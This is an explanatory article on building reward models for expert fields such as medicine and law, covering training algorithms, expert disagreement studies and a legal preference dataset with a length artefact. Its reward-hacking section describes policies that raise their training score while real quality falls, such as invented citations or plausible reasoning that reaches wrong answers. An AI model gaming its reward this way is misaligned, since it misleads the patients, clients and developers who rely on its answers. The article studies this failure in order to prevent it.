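# Designing reward models for expert fields: expert preferences, fabricated content and changing standards

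## What a reward model is and why expert fields are hard for it

A reward model takes a question and a language model's answer and returns a number that estimates how a person would judge the answer. Developers use these scores to train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This approach suits tasks that have no exact test of success, such as deciding whether a treatment plan suits a frail patient or whether a contract clause protects the client who asked for it. Medicine, law and similar fields are hard for reward models because only trained professionals can judge the answers reliably, the answers contain factual claims that may be false, and the rules that make an answer correct change from time to time.

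The method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and fitted a reward function to their answers. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a team of 40 contractors to apply the method to a broad range of written instructions. Their labellers preferred answers from a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

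Christiano and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to teach AI systems, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't produce themselves. Their contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. But in an expert field, recognising a good answer takes skill too.

### The training loop

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes a loop with these steps:

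1. The training program draws a prompt, that is, a question or an instruction, from a dataset.
2. The policy writes an answer, or several.
3. The reward model gives each answer a score. A frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage, the reference model, computes how probable the same text was at the start, and the program applies a penalty for drift away from it.
4. An optimisation algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that answers with good results become more probable.

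The loop then starts again with new prompts and the changed policy, often for thousands of batches or more.

No person takes part in these four steps. Ouyang and colleagues prepared the policy with human demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts, some written by the labellers) and fitted the reward model to human rankings (33,000 prompts), but the final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. An error in the reward model therefore passes into the policy unless the developers stop to collect new human judgements.

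### From comparisons to scores

The usual raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: two answers to the same question, with a mark on the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects such pairs to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other.

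Developers typically build a reward model by taking a language model, adding a final layer that outputs one number, and training the whole model to assign high probability to the choices people made. The loss for one pair of answers is −log sigmoid(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). This loss is 0.29 when the preferred answer scores 1.1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.39 when it scores 1.1 lower.

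The formula determines only the differences between scores. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes safe to act on. An answer can also win a comparison without being correct. Labellers pick the better of the answers they see, as Lambert notes in the textbook, and sometimes all of those answers are wrong. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose, the clearer one still wins, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

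### How scores change the policy

Some questions are easier than others, so a raw score is a poor guide to how far the policy should move. Training algorithms work instead with an advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes the expectation from the policy's own attempts. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes

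advantage = reward of the answer − mean reward of its group

The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a question about a drug interaction receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, the differences are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation (0.28) turns the outer differences into about +1.4 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 would produce the same values, so a small difference that may be pure noise in the reward model changes the policy as much as a large one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but as Lambert explains, hard questions on which only one or two attempts succeed then count for less.

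GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If every answer in the group repeats the same outdated dose and loses the same number of points for it, the penalty cancels out and the policy learns nothing about the dose. When the reward is one score for the whole answer, GRPO also gives every word in the answer the same advantage, so the update can reinforce an invented reference along with the good consultation note that contains it.

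The penalty for drift holds the policy near the model it started from. Its usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answers the policy writes. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, leaving less room to increase the reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the optimal policy under this objective, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its relative odds are multiplied by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The penalty limits how far a faulty score can move the policy, but it limits improvements just as much.

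By 2026 the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had dropped this penalty. Lambert links its declining use to the spread of rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A project that depends on a learned reward model has less reason to drop it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself, scoring an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the fixed set of pairs DPO relies on does not adapt as the policy's behaviour changes.

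### Three sources of reward

The loop works in the same way whatever produces the number. In an expert field there are three practical candidates.

A reward model trained on experts' comparisons of answers needs no reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write that a learned model is useful when reference answers do not exist, cost too much or are difficult to verify. Much professional advice fits that description. Developers can collect comparisons wherever they can recruit enough professionals, and comparisons are well suited to qualities that experts recognise more easily than they can define, such as whether an answer puts the urgent problem first.

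A judge with a rubric is a language model that checks whether an answer meets each item in a list of weighted criteria, instead of comparing answers. A criterion might be "tells a patient with sudden chest pain to call an ambulance" or "states the deadline for filing the claim". This method can be used when experts can put into words what a good answer contains. They write the criteria once, and the judge can apply them to any number of answers.

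Evidence on how language models prompted to act as judges compare with trained reward models is mixed. Lambert reports that the judges tend to do worse on tests of reward models, though they are cheaper to set up. Liu and colleagues find that, with the same base model, models that write a critique before scoring typically beat models that output only a number on some reasoning tasks. Lambert's comparison does not hold the base model fixed, and neither result comes from medicine or law. Pan and colleagues cite work showing that judges are also biased towards their own output and affected by the order in which the answers appear.

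A program or database gives the most reliable signal but can check the least. Liu and colleagues describe such checkers as giving clear pass-or-fail verdicts but typically depending on an accessible correct answer. In medicine, a program can compare a stated dose with a formulary, or an exam answer with the key. In law, it can confirm that a cited case exists and contains a quoted sentence, but a simple lookup cannot establish whether the case supports the argument. A developer training a model to write legal memos might therefore check the citations against a case database, have a judge confirm that the memo covers the issues in the rubric, and use a reward model fitted to lawyers' comparisons to score the quality of the advice.

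### Reward hacking

All three sources produce scores that are only proxies for quality. Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises but real quality stays the same or falls. Christiano and colleagues warned of this problem with simple hand-written rewards, which they said often lead to behaviour that "optimizes our reward function without actually satisfying our preferences".

A reward model's score differs from an answer's quality even before developers use it to train a policy. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the model has to compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the labeller's background and how the interface presented the choice. Developers fit the model to predict which answer people pick, which is a different goal from producing a good policy.

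Training then widens the gap, because the policy's answers become less and less like those in the comparison data. According to Pan and colleagues, the reward model has to extrapolate where it could once interpolate. The optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well by mistake. Researchers have produced this effect with both preference models and rubric judges.

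Some failures are easy to spot, such as repeated text or a sudden switch of language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also mentions mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an extremely wrong answer. This kind of failure is more worrying in an expert field because only someone who knows the subject will notice it. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. For a medical or legal model, this requires going back to the experts repeatedly.

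### Three demands of expert fields

Experts are scarce, and they disagree. Most of the example answers that developers use to teach models to follow instructions are now synthetic, but Lambert names healthcare and law as areas that still need human data. Collecting more labels does not remove the disagreement. Two competent cardiologists may differ on whether an 85-year-old who falls often should take a blood thinner, and two employment lawyers given the same facts may differ on whether to settle now or go to trial. If two experts out of three prefer answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a score about 0.7 higher than the other answer. The gap would be the same if all three found A very slightly better and chose it two times out of three, so the scores don't show whether the experts disagree or all find the choice close.

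Second, labellers in expert fields must recognise invented content. Suppose a parent asks about a child's medicine. One answer gives an exact dose per kilogram and cites a trial that never took place, while another asks for the child's weight and recommends calling the pharmacist. Or suppose a lawyer asks for precedents, and one answer cites three fictitious cases that fit perfectly, while another reports that it found no binding authority. A hurried labeller may well prefer the invention in both cases because it looks more complete. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. A labeller can check those answers against the text, but for an open question about a drug or a precedent, the labeller has to know the truth or look it up.

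Finally, the correct answer can change when the guideline, statute or professional rule behind it changes. If a medical society lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should begin treatment from 140 to 130, advice to wait at 135, correct until then, becomes wrong. If a legislature shortens the time limit for a claim from three years to two, an answer that tells a client there is still half a year left may now cause the client to lose the case. A developer can correct a database entry or rewrite a rubric criterion in minutes, but a reward model holds the old standard implicitly in parameters learned from thousands of comparisons. It would keep rewarding answers based on the old standard, and a test on comparisons from the same period would not reveal the error.

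## Collecting expert judgements and handling disagreement

Developers can ask experts to judge answers in several ways, and the form of the question determines how much of an expert's time each judgement takes and what the reward model can learn from it. When experts disagree, developers also have to decide what the model should learn from the disagreement.

### Forms of judgement

| Form | What the expert does | What the training data gain |
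|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Reads two answers and picks one | Which answer is better, but not why |
| Rating scale | Gives one answer a number, such as 1 to 5 | A level of quality, which also depends on how strict the expert is |
| Rating per dimension | Rates accuracy, safety, tone and so on separately | Which quality is weak, if the expert can keep them apart |
| Written critique | Marks passages and explains what is wrong | Where the fault lies and why |
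| Correction | Rewrites the answer | A better answer, and a preference pair made of the two versions |

A comparison can also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes forms with a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and others with an eight-point scale that doesn't allow a tie. Developers often keep only the direction of the preference when they train the reward model, which discards the difference between "slightly better" and "much better".

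Experts also seem to agree more on comparisons than on scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings both ways, and their comparisons were more consistent than their scores in 14 of 15 groups of judgements. Judging treatment plans is a different task, but one likely reason for the result applies to both. Two experts who differ in strictness can still put answers in the same order. Ratings also show how good each answer is, which comparisons leave out. A developer can recover part of this information with one extra question, such as whether the expert would send the better answer to a patient or client without changes.

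Asking for reasons adds little time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators who compared two long answers about a supplied document. Choosing between them took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also marked good and bad passages and ticked reasons, the task took 455 seconds, 9% more, probably because careful reading takes most of the effort either way. A language model then rewrote the passages that annotators disliked, and each edit became a preference pair. In human comparisons, the policy trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on choices alone. The experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers, and the documents were Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. In medicine, an expert would also have to check the rewrites, since a model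 told that a dose is wrong may replace it with another wrong dose.

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts fill in a form that takes less than five minutes per question. They see three answers side by side, choose a favourite and write comments. They also say how well the question fits their own knowledge, so that developers can give more weight to people who know the subject.

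Correcting answers takes more work. CH-Wang and colleagues note that direct editing is hard to scale and often mentally demanding. It is worth the effort when every sampled answer is wrong.

Expert time also has to fit the training schedule. According to Lambert, comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so experts cannot do all the work in advance. In his example, a contract for about $500,000 has weekly deliveries over six weeks, and developers can expect to throw away more of the early batches. Tiredness also affects experts' judgements. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Short sessions and a random order of answers should limit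 this problem, and showing each expert a few answers twice reveals how consistent they are.

### Measuring agreement

To find out how far experts agree, developers have several of them judge the same answers. The raw percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

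Suppose two lawyers each approve 80 of 100 memos and agree on 80. If they decided independently, they would agree on 68% of memos (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa counts ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings:

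α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. A negative alpha means that ratings of the same answer differ more than ratings picked at random. Krippendorff's rule is to draw no conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings. It estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, rather than from the raters. A common convention calls values below 0.40 poor and values of 0.75 or more excellent. Averaging the ratings of k experts raises the figure:

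ICC of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

How low agreement between experts affects a reward model depends on the cause. Careless or tired raters add noise, which shrinks the score gaps that the model learns, but collecting more labels averages the noise out. A rater who is stricter than the others distorts pooled ratings, because some answers score low only because that person rated them. This strictness cancels out when the same rater compares two answers. But if experts want different things from an answer, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of a compromise between them.

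### When lay raters are enough

Lay raters cost less than experts and are easier to find, and they are the right people to ask whether a letter to a patient is clear or a reply feels helpful. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested what lay raters miss in emotional support. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts, once with no assigned role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. They distinguished three things a reply can do: soothe the poster, reframe the situation, or endorse the poster's reading of it, for example that a colleague acted out of malice.

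Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies. Online, 94 American adults rated those 60 and 30 others, with about three people per reply. Where both trained raters had marked soothing, a majority of the lay raters also marked it in 86% of cases, but for endorsement they did so in only 60% (18 of 30). The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies almost equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although in the full set the friend's replies endorsed the writer's view more often. A reward model fitted to these helpfulness ratings would probably give both kinds of reply similar scores.

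With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters were also an imperfect standard, since their kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing but only 0.40 for endorsement. On endorsement, the lay raters' average matched the experts' average about as well as the two experts matched each other (0.41). The study still supports having lay raters judge clarity, warmth and whether they would welcome an answer, while experts check whether it is true, safe and professionally sound.

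### When experts disagree: a study of psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint calibration session, each psychiatrist rated every reply on eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote it.

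| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
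| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Agreement between single raters was poor on every factor, with an ICC of 0.269 for all factors pooled. If further psychiatrists disagreed in the same way, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists for the pooled factors and 32 for boundaries. The psychiatrists' ratings of severity and likelihood of harm were also highly correlated (0.914), so rating the two separately added little information.

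Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous subjects. They measured it as the average distance of the ratings from their mean, which was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies that might reinforce hallucinations drew marginally more disagreement than those on suicide, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 of a point on a five-point scale.

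In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different clinical approaches. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. These differences affected how they scored boundaries. C gave a high mark only if the reply stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A had given a 4.

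The negative alpha for boundaries is less alarming than it looks, because it can arise when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as one rater scoring high where others scored low. But if one rater gives three answers a 3, a 4 and a 5, and another gives all three a 2, alpha is about −0.46, although the two never rank the answers in opposite orders. The small positive ICC for the same factor also suggests a difference in strictness. In a pairwise comparison, C would probably have called most replies equal on boundaries. That would remove much of the measured disagreement, but it wouldn't settle what an AI should disclose.

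The study has only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it cannot separate the effect of the approach from one person's habits. All three trained in the United States, and none rated a reply twice. The paper also contradicts itself on which end of the two harm scales means more harm, so it is unclear whether C saw the replies as the most harmful or the least. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It shows that calibrated experts can disagree this much, but not how often they do.

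### Physicians, lawyers and finance professionals

HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, offers a much larger sample. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers to health questions, and 186 of them judged whether particular answers met a criterion, giving 60,896 judgements. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of the criteria as met, a rough calculation puts kappa just under 0.4. The original HealthBench study reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. These lower figures probably come from macro F1, a measure that gives the rarer verdict "not met" as much weight as "met".

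Differences in physicians' overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the psychiatrists' results, because a clinical approach that favours some answers over others would show up in the 81.8% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explains.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, and on 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. The rate was about the same, 13.4%, where medicine itself has no settled answer. Developers can therefore prevent some disagreement by adding the patient's age, medicines or kidney function before anyone rates the answers, but missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be inconsistency within one person, which the data can't show because 94%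 of cases had just two graders and no physician graded a case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of difficult breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 weighted criteria. The legal contributors held law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience. Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. When two experts checked answers against the criteria in 101 tasks, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589. These results suggest that professionals can largely agree on what a good answer contains but differ on whether a given answer contains it. However, the two figures use different measures, and reviewers may be reluctant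 to reject a colleague's work.

Narrow questions may help with disagreement. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated grader that used yes-or-no criteria reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.876 with clinical experts, against 0.291 for one that gave holistic scores. However, those figures compare an automated grader with experts rather than experts with each other.

HealthBench and PRBench are public, so a project can use them as a first source of expert judgements. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a related set, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases from clinicians' own questions. A developer who trains on any of these sets can no longer use that set as an independent test.

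### Combining judgements that differ

Suppose someone writes that they have been thinking about death, and two experts rate two possible replies. One reply tells the person to call a crisis line now, and the other offers only general sympathy. The first expert gives the crisis line reply a 5 and the second gives it a 1. Both give the sympathetic reply a 3.

Both replies have a mean of 3, though neither expert thinks they are equal. If the reward is the mean, GRPO gives the two replies the same advantage. A third reply, as vague as the bland one but warmer, might get a 4 and a 3. Its mean of 3.5 is the highest of the three, so training moves the policy towards it, even though the first expert still prefers the directive reply. Developers should store each expert's ratings, since nobody can reconstruct them from the mean.

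A majority vote reduces the effect of individual slips. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But the vote keeps only the most common verdict, so a 2-to-1 split is treated the same as a unanimous decision. If two of the three experts share an approach, that approach wins whenever they vote together. Voting also fails when raters share a blind spot, as the lay raters did with endorsement, and it produces a tie when there are only two experts and they disagree.

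In adjudication, the experts discuss the case until they agree, or a senior colleague decides. Experts can catch a misread question or an overlooked fact by discussing the case. In *EditScore* (2025), a study of image editing, annotators who discussed their rankings in pairs agreed more often than those working alone, and one pair's rankings matched the majority of the whole panel more than 97% of the time. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would help their psychiatrists, who had already attended a calibration session. Further discussion might produce conformity, and to settle the dispute over boundaries, someone would have to give up a defensible clinical view. Adjudication is better suited to factual disputes, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy or whether a filing deadline has passed.

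Soft labels preserve the split. The reward model learns to predict the share q of experts who prefer answer A, using the loss

−q × log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−gap)

where the gap is A's score minus B's. The loss is smallest when the gap equals ln(q / (1 − q)). A 2-to-1 split gives ln 2, or about 0.69, and an even split gives 0. Unanimity implies an infinite gap, so developers usually need to cap q a little below 1.

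This reflects disagreement more accurately than a majority vote, but it protects the minority view less than it seems to. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), a reward gap of ln 2 multiplies the relative odds of the majority's answer by about 1,000, so the policy will give that answer almost every time. Small panels are also a poor guide to a profession's opinion. If a profession is evenly divided, a panel of three will be unanimous one time in four.

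Another option is to train one reward model per school of practice. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before they start rating. They also point to jury learning, a method that predicts how individual raters would judge and lets the developer choose whose votes count. Each score then reflects a view that some practitioner actually holds. In the example, one model would favour the directive reply and the other the bland one. However, labels are already scarce, and each model learns from only some of them. Somebody also has to choose between the models. A crisis line can pick the approach its own clinicians follow, but the developer of a general assistant can't know whether the next user will be curious or in danger.

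Developers can also restrict the reward to qualities on which experts agree, which requires measuring agreement for each quality. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of an assistant for maternal health, experts' weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for fit with local conditions and 0.14 for communication, so correctness is the strongest candidate for inclusion. This restriction avoids treating contested opinions as facts, but it can also remove the qualities that matter most. In the psychiatrists' study, no factor reaches an alpha of 0.67, and a looser threshold would keep active listening but drop boundaries and harm. Training can then change the policy's behaviour on the omitted qualities without affecting the score.

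In the crisis example, both experts might agree that a reply must give a working phone number and must not describe suicide methods. The reward could cover these points, while the clinicians responsible for the service decide how directive the replies should be. Jafari and colleagues would also treat strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review once the system is in use.

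## Training a reward model on expert comparisons

The reward model behind InstructGPT learned from human rankings on 33,000 prompts. CH-Wang and colleagues found that each comparison of long answers took seven minutes. At that rate, experts would need about 3,800 hours to make 33,000 comparisons. In medicine and law, developers can ask experts for less, such as questions with reference answers or a list of the qualities that matter, and have language models produce and label the comparisons. How well this works depends on how developers turn the experts' contributions into preference pairs.

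### From 100 questions to 1,220 pairs

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces LegalRewardBench, a set of legal preference pairs. It is meant for systems that search legal documents and pass what they find to a language model along with the question. A good answer is grounded, meaning that the supplied passages support its claims. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should abstain (decline to answer).

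They started from an existing set of 100 questions that experts had written about the Criminal Charge Book of the Australian state of Victoria. Each question comes with a passage that supports the answer and a reference answer. The pairs took four steps:

1. For each question, the researchers assembled six contexts of ten passages. Three contain the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contain only distractors, with the supporting passage and everything else on its topic removed. The distractors come from random selection, a keyword search or a search by meaning.
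2. Four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, answered every question from every context. This gave 2,400 answers.
3. A judge, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer as an attempt or an abstention. It then checked the attempts for faithfulness (do the supplied passages support the claims?), correctness (does the conclusion match the expert's reference answer?) and completeness (does the answer include the essential rule, condition or exception?).
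4. An ordered rule compared the four answers to each question and context two at a time.

When the context contains the supporting passage, an answer that attempts the question ranks above one that abstains. Between two attempts, the more faithful one ranks higher, with ties broken by correctness and then completeness. When the passage is missing, an abstention ranks above an attempt, and no other criterion applies. In one example where the passage is present, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the passage states that the court may do so. An answer that explains this ranks above one that calls the context insufficient.

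Of 3,600 comparisons, about two thirds were ties, which the researchers discarded. The other 1,220 became preference pairs.

| What decides the pair | Preferred answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt or abstention, passage present | The attempt | 610 |
| Attempt or abstention, passage missing | The abstention | 347 |
| Faithfulness | The better supported attempt | 169 |
| Correctness | The attempt with the right conclusion | 56 |
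| Completeness | The attempt with the essential legal point | 38 |

In almost four in five pairs, the preference depends on whether to answer at all, and in only 56 pairs does it depend on whether the legal conclusion is right. A reward model trained on this set will therefore mostly learn when to answer and will learn very little about law.

Distractor passages on a related subject lead to more invented answers than random ones. When the supporting passage was missing, the four models correctly abstained in 95% of cases with random passages, but in only 74% with passages from either kind of search. Related passages are therefore more useful for building pairs that teach the reward model to reject invention, since each of those pairs needs an invented answer.

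The rule's ranking of answers is a value judgement that a lawyer might dispute. When the passage is present, the rule ranks even a wrong answer above an abstention, although how much reward each should get is a separate design decision. It also ranks a fully supported answer with the wrong conclusion above a correct answer that adds one unsupported remark.

No legal expert checked the labels. Franzone and colleagues had three other language models relabel all the answers, and the preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of the pairs and reversed in 1.2%. This agreement comes mainly from the easy task of telling an attempt to answer from an abstention, which the models could nearly always do. Where the preference depended on that difference, it held in 99.8% of pairs. These figures imply that it held in only about 62% of the 263 pairs decided by faithfulness, correctness or completeness,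 and most of the others became ties. If a project has a few days of a lawyer's time, it would be best used to check these 263 pairs.

### The length artefact

The researchers trained several models on these pairs with DPO. They used the probability that the trained model gives an answer as that answer's score, rather than adding a layer that outputs a score. This score leaves out the comparison to a reference model that DPO makes during training.

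The score a language model gives an answer depends on the answer's length. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the usual score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Suppose an abstention has 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and a full answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. The abstention scores higher (−6.9 against −22.3), although each token of the full answer has a higher probability. If the scores are averaged per token, the full answer scores higher (−0.22 against −0.69).

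In the raw legal pairs, abstentions averaged 11 or 12 tokens and the attempts they were paired with averaged 94 to 104. A model could therefore learn from length instead of evidence. Always picking the longer answer would get about 64% of the answer-or-abstain pairs right.

To remove this cue, Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, rewrite the short answers. It expanded one-line abstentions that should win into refusals of two or three sentences that explain what is missing. The researchers then used 280 length-balanced legal pairs, held out of training, to test models trained on different data. Guessing would score 50%.

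| Training data | Ministral-8B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| General pairs only | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Raw legal pairs | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| Raw legal and general pairs | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% | 81.1% |
| Length-balanced legal and general pairs | 84.9% | 81.4% |

Training on the raw legal pairs barely helped, and general pairs with no legal content helped more. Balancing the lengths raised Ministral-8B's score by about 20 points over the raw pairs. Franzone and colleagues attribute the gain to removing the length cue, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

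One reason is that the test pairs were rewritten in the same way as the balanced training pairs, so the models trained on raw pairs were tested on a kind of comparison that was not in their training data.

The rewriting also changed what many pairs test. In the 610 pairs where an attempted answer should beat a short abstention, it replaced the abstention with an answer from Ministral-8B, which was told to ignore the context and answer confidently from general knowledge. Comparing a grounded answer with one that ignores the documents is useful, but the legal data no longer penalise a model for abstaining when the documents contain the answer. The prompt also forbade the replacement answers to cite the context, so a model might do well by favouring any answer that mentions the supplied documents.

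A developer can avoid this side effect by lengthening the wrongful abstentions too and adding the invented answers as extra pairs. They can detect the problem before training by comparing the average length of preferred and rejected answers for each type of pair, which takes minutes.

The researchers divided the data by question, so the 280 test pairs come from only 20 questions. They give a 95% confidence interval of 80.4% to 88.7% for one run of the best Ministral-8B model, but the calculation treats the pairs as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The difference between the last two rows of the table may therefore be noise, but the gap between raw and balanced pairs is too large to be noise and appears in both models.

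The rejected answers are essential to the training data. Ministral-8B scored 58.3% on the 156 pairs of the final test set when the researchers trained it only to imitate the preferred answers, and 91.7% when they used DPO on the same data. DPO has an advantage here because it directly trains the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, which is what the test measures. All the experiments took 88 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, so computing cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for similar projects.

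### General pairs and other legal systems

The general pairs come from ContextualJudgeBench, a 2025 set of 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied documents. They cover refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. On 373 test pairs, most models without special training did only slightly better than chance. They did well on conciseness, where the shorter answer tends to be preferred, and badly on completeness.

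Reward models built for general chat can fail badly on abstention. One such model, Skywork-Reward-8B, preferred the abstention in only 2% of the cases where the documents didn't contain the answer. A policy trained on its scores would learn to answer even in those cases. Ministral-8B chose correctly in 30% of them before training and in 78% after training on general and balanced legal pairs. Its completeness scores rose from 28% to 50% for question answering and from 38% to 45% for summaries, but both are still no better than guessing. Franzone and colleagues attribute the low completeness scores to the mix of training data, since the legal set has 25 refusal pairs for every completeness pair. If experts care about a quality that rarely decides a comparison, developers have to collect more pairs in which it does, or repeat the ones they have.

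The researchers used two sets of American questions to test whether the training carries over to another legal system. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model almost always answered "yes", so it got every "yes" question right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right, so it had begun to use the statute. But two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, gained only 2.6 and 2.2 points on the same questions.

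Ministral-8B's score on 117 bar exam questions rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain of five correct answers that could easily be due to chance. The bar exam requires choosing between competing legal arguments, while the housing questions mostly require reading a statute correctly. The results are consistent with the view that checking answers against a document transfers more easily than legal reasoning, but only one of the six comparisons showed a clear success, which isn't enough to establish it.

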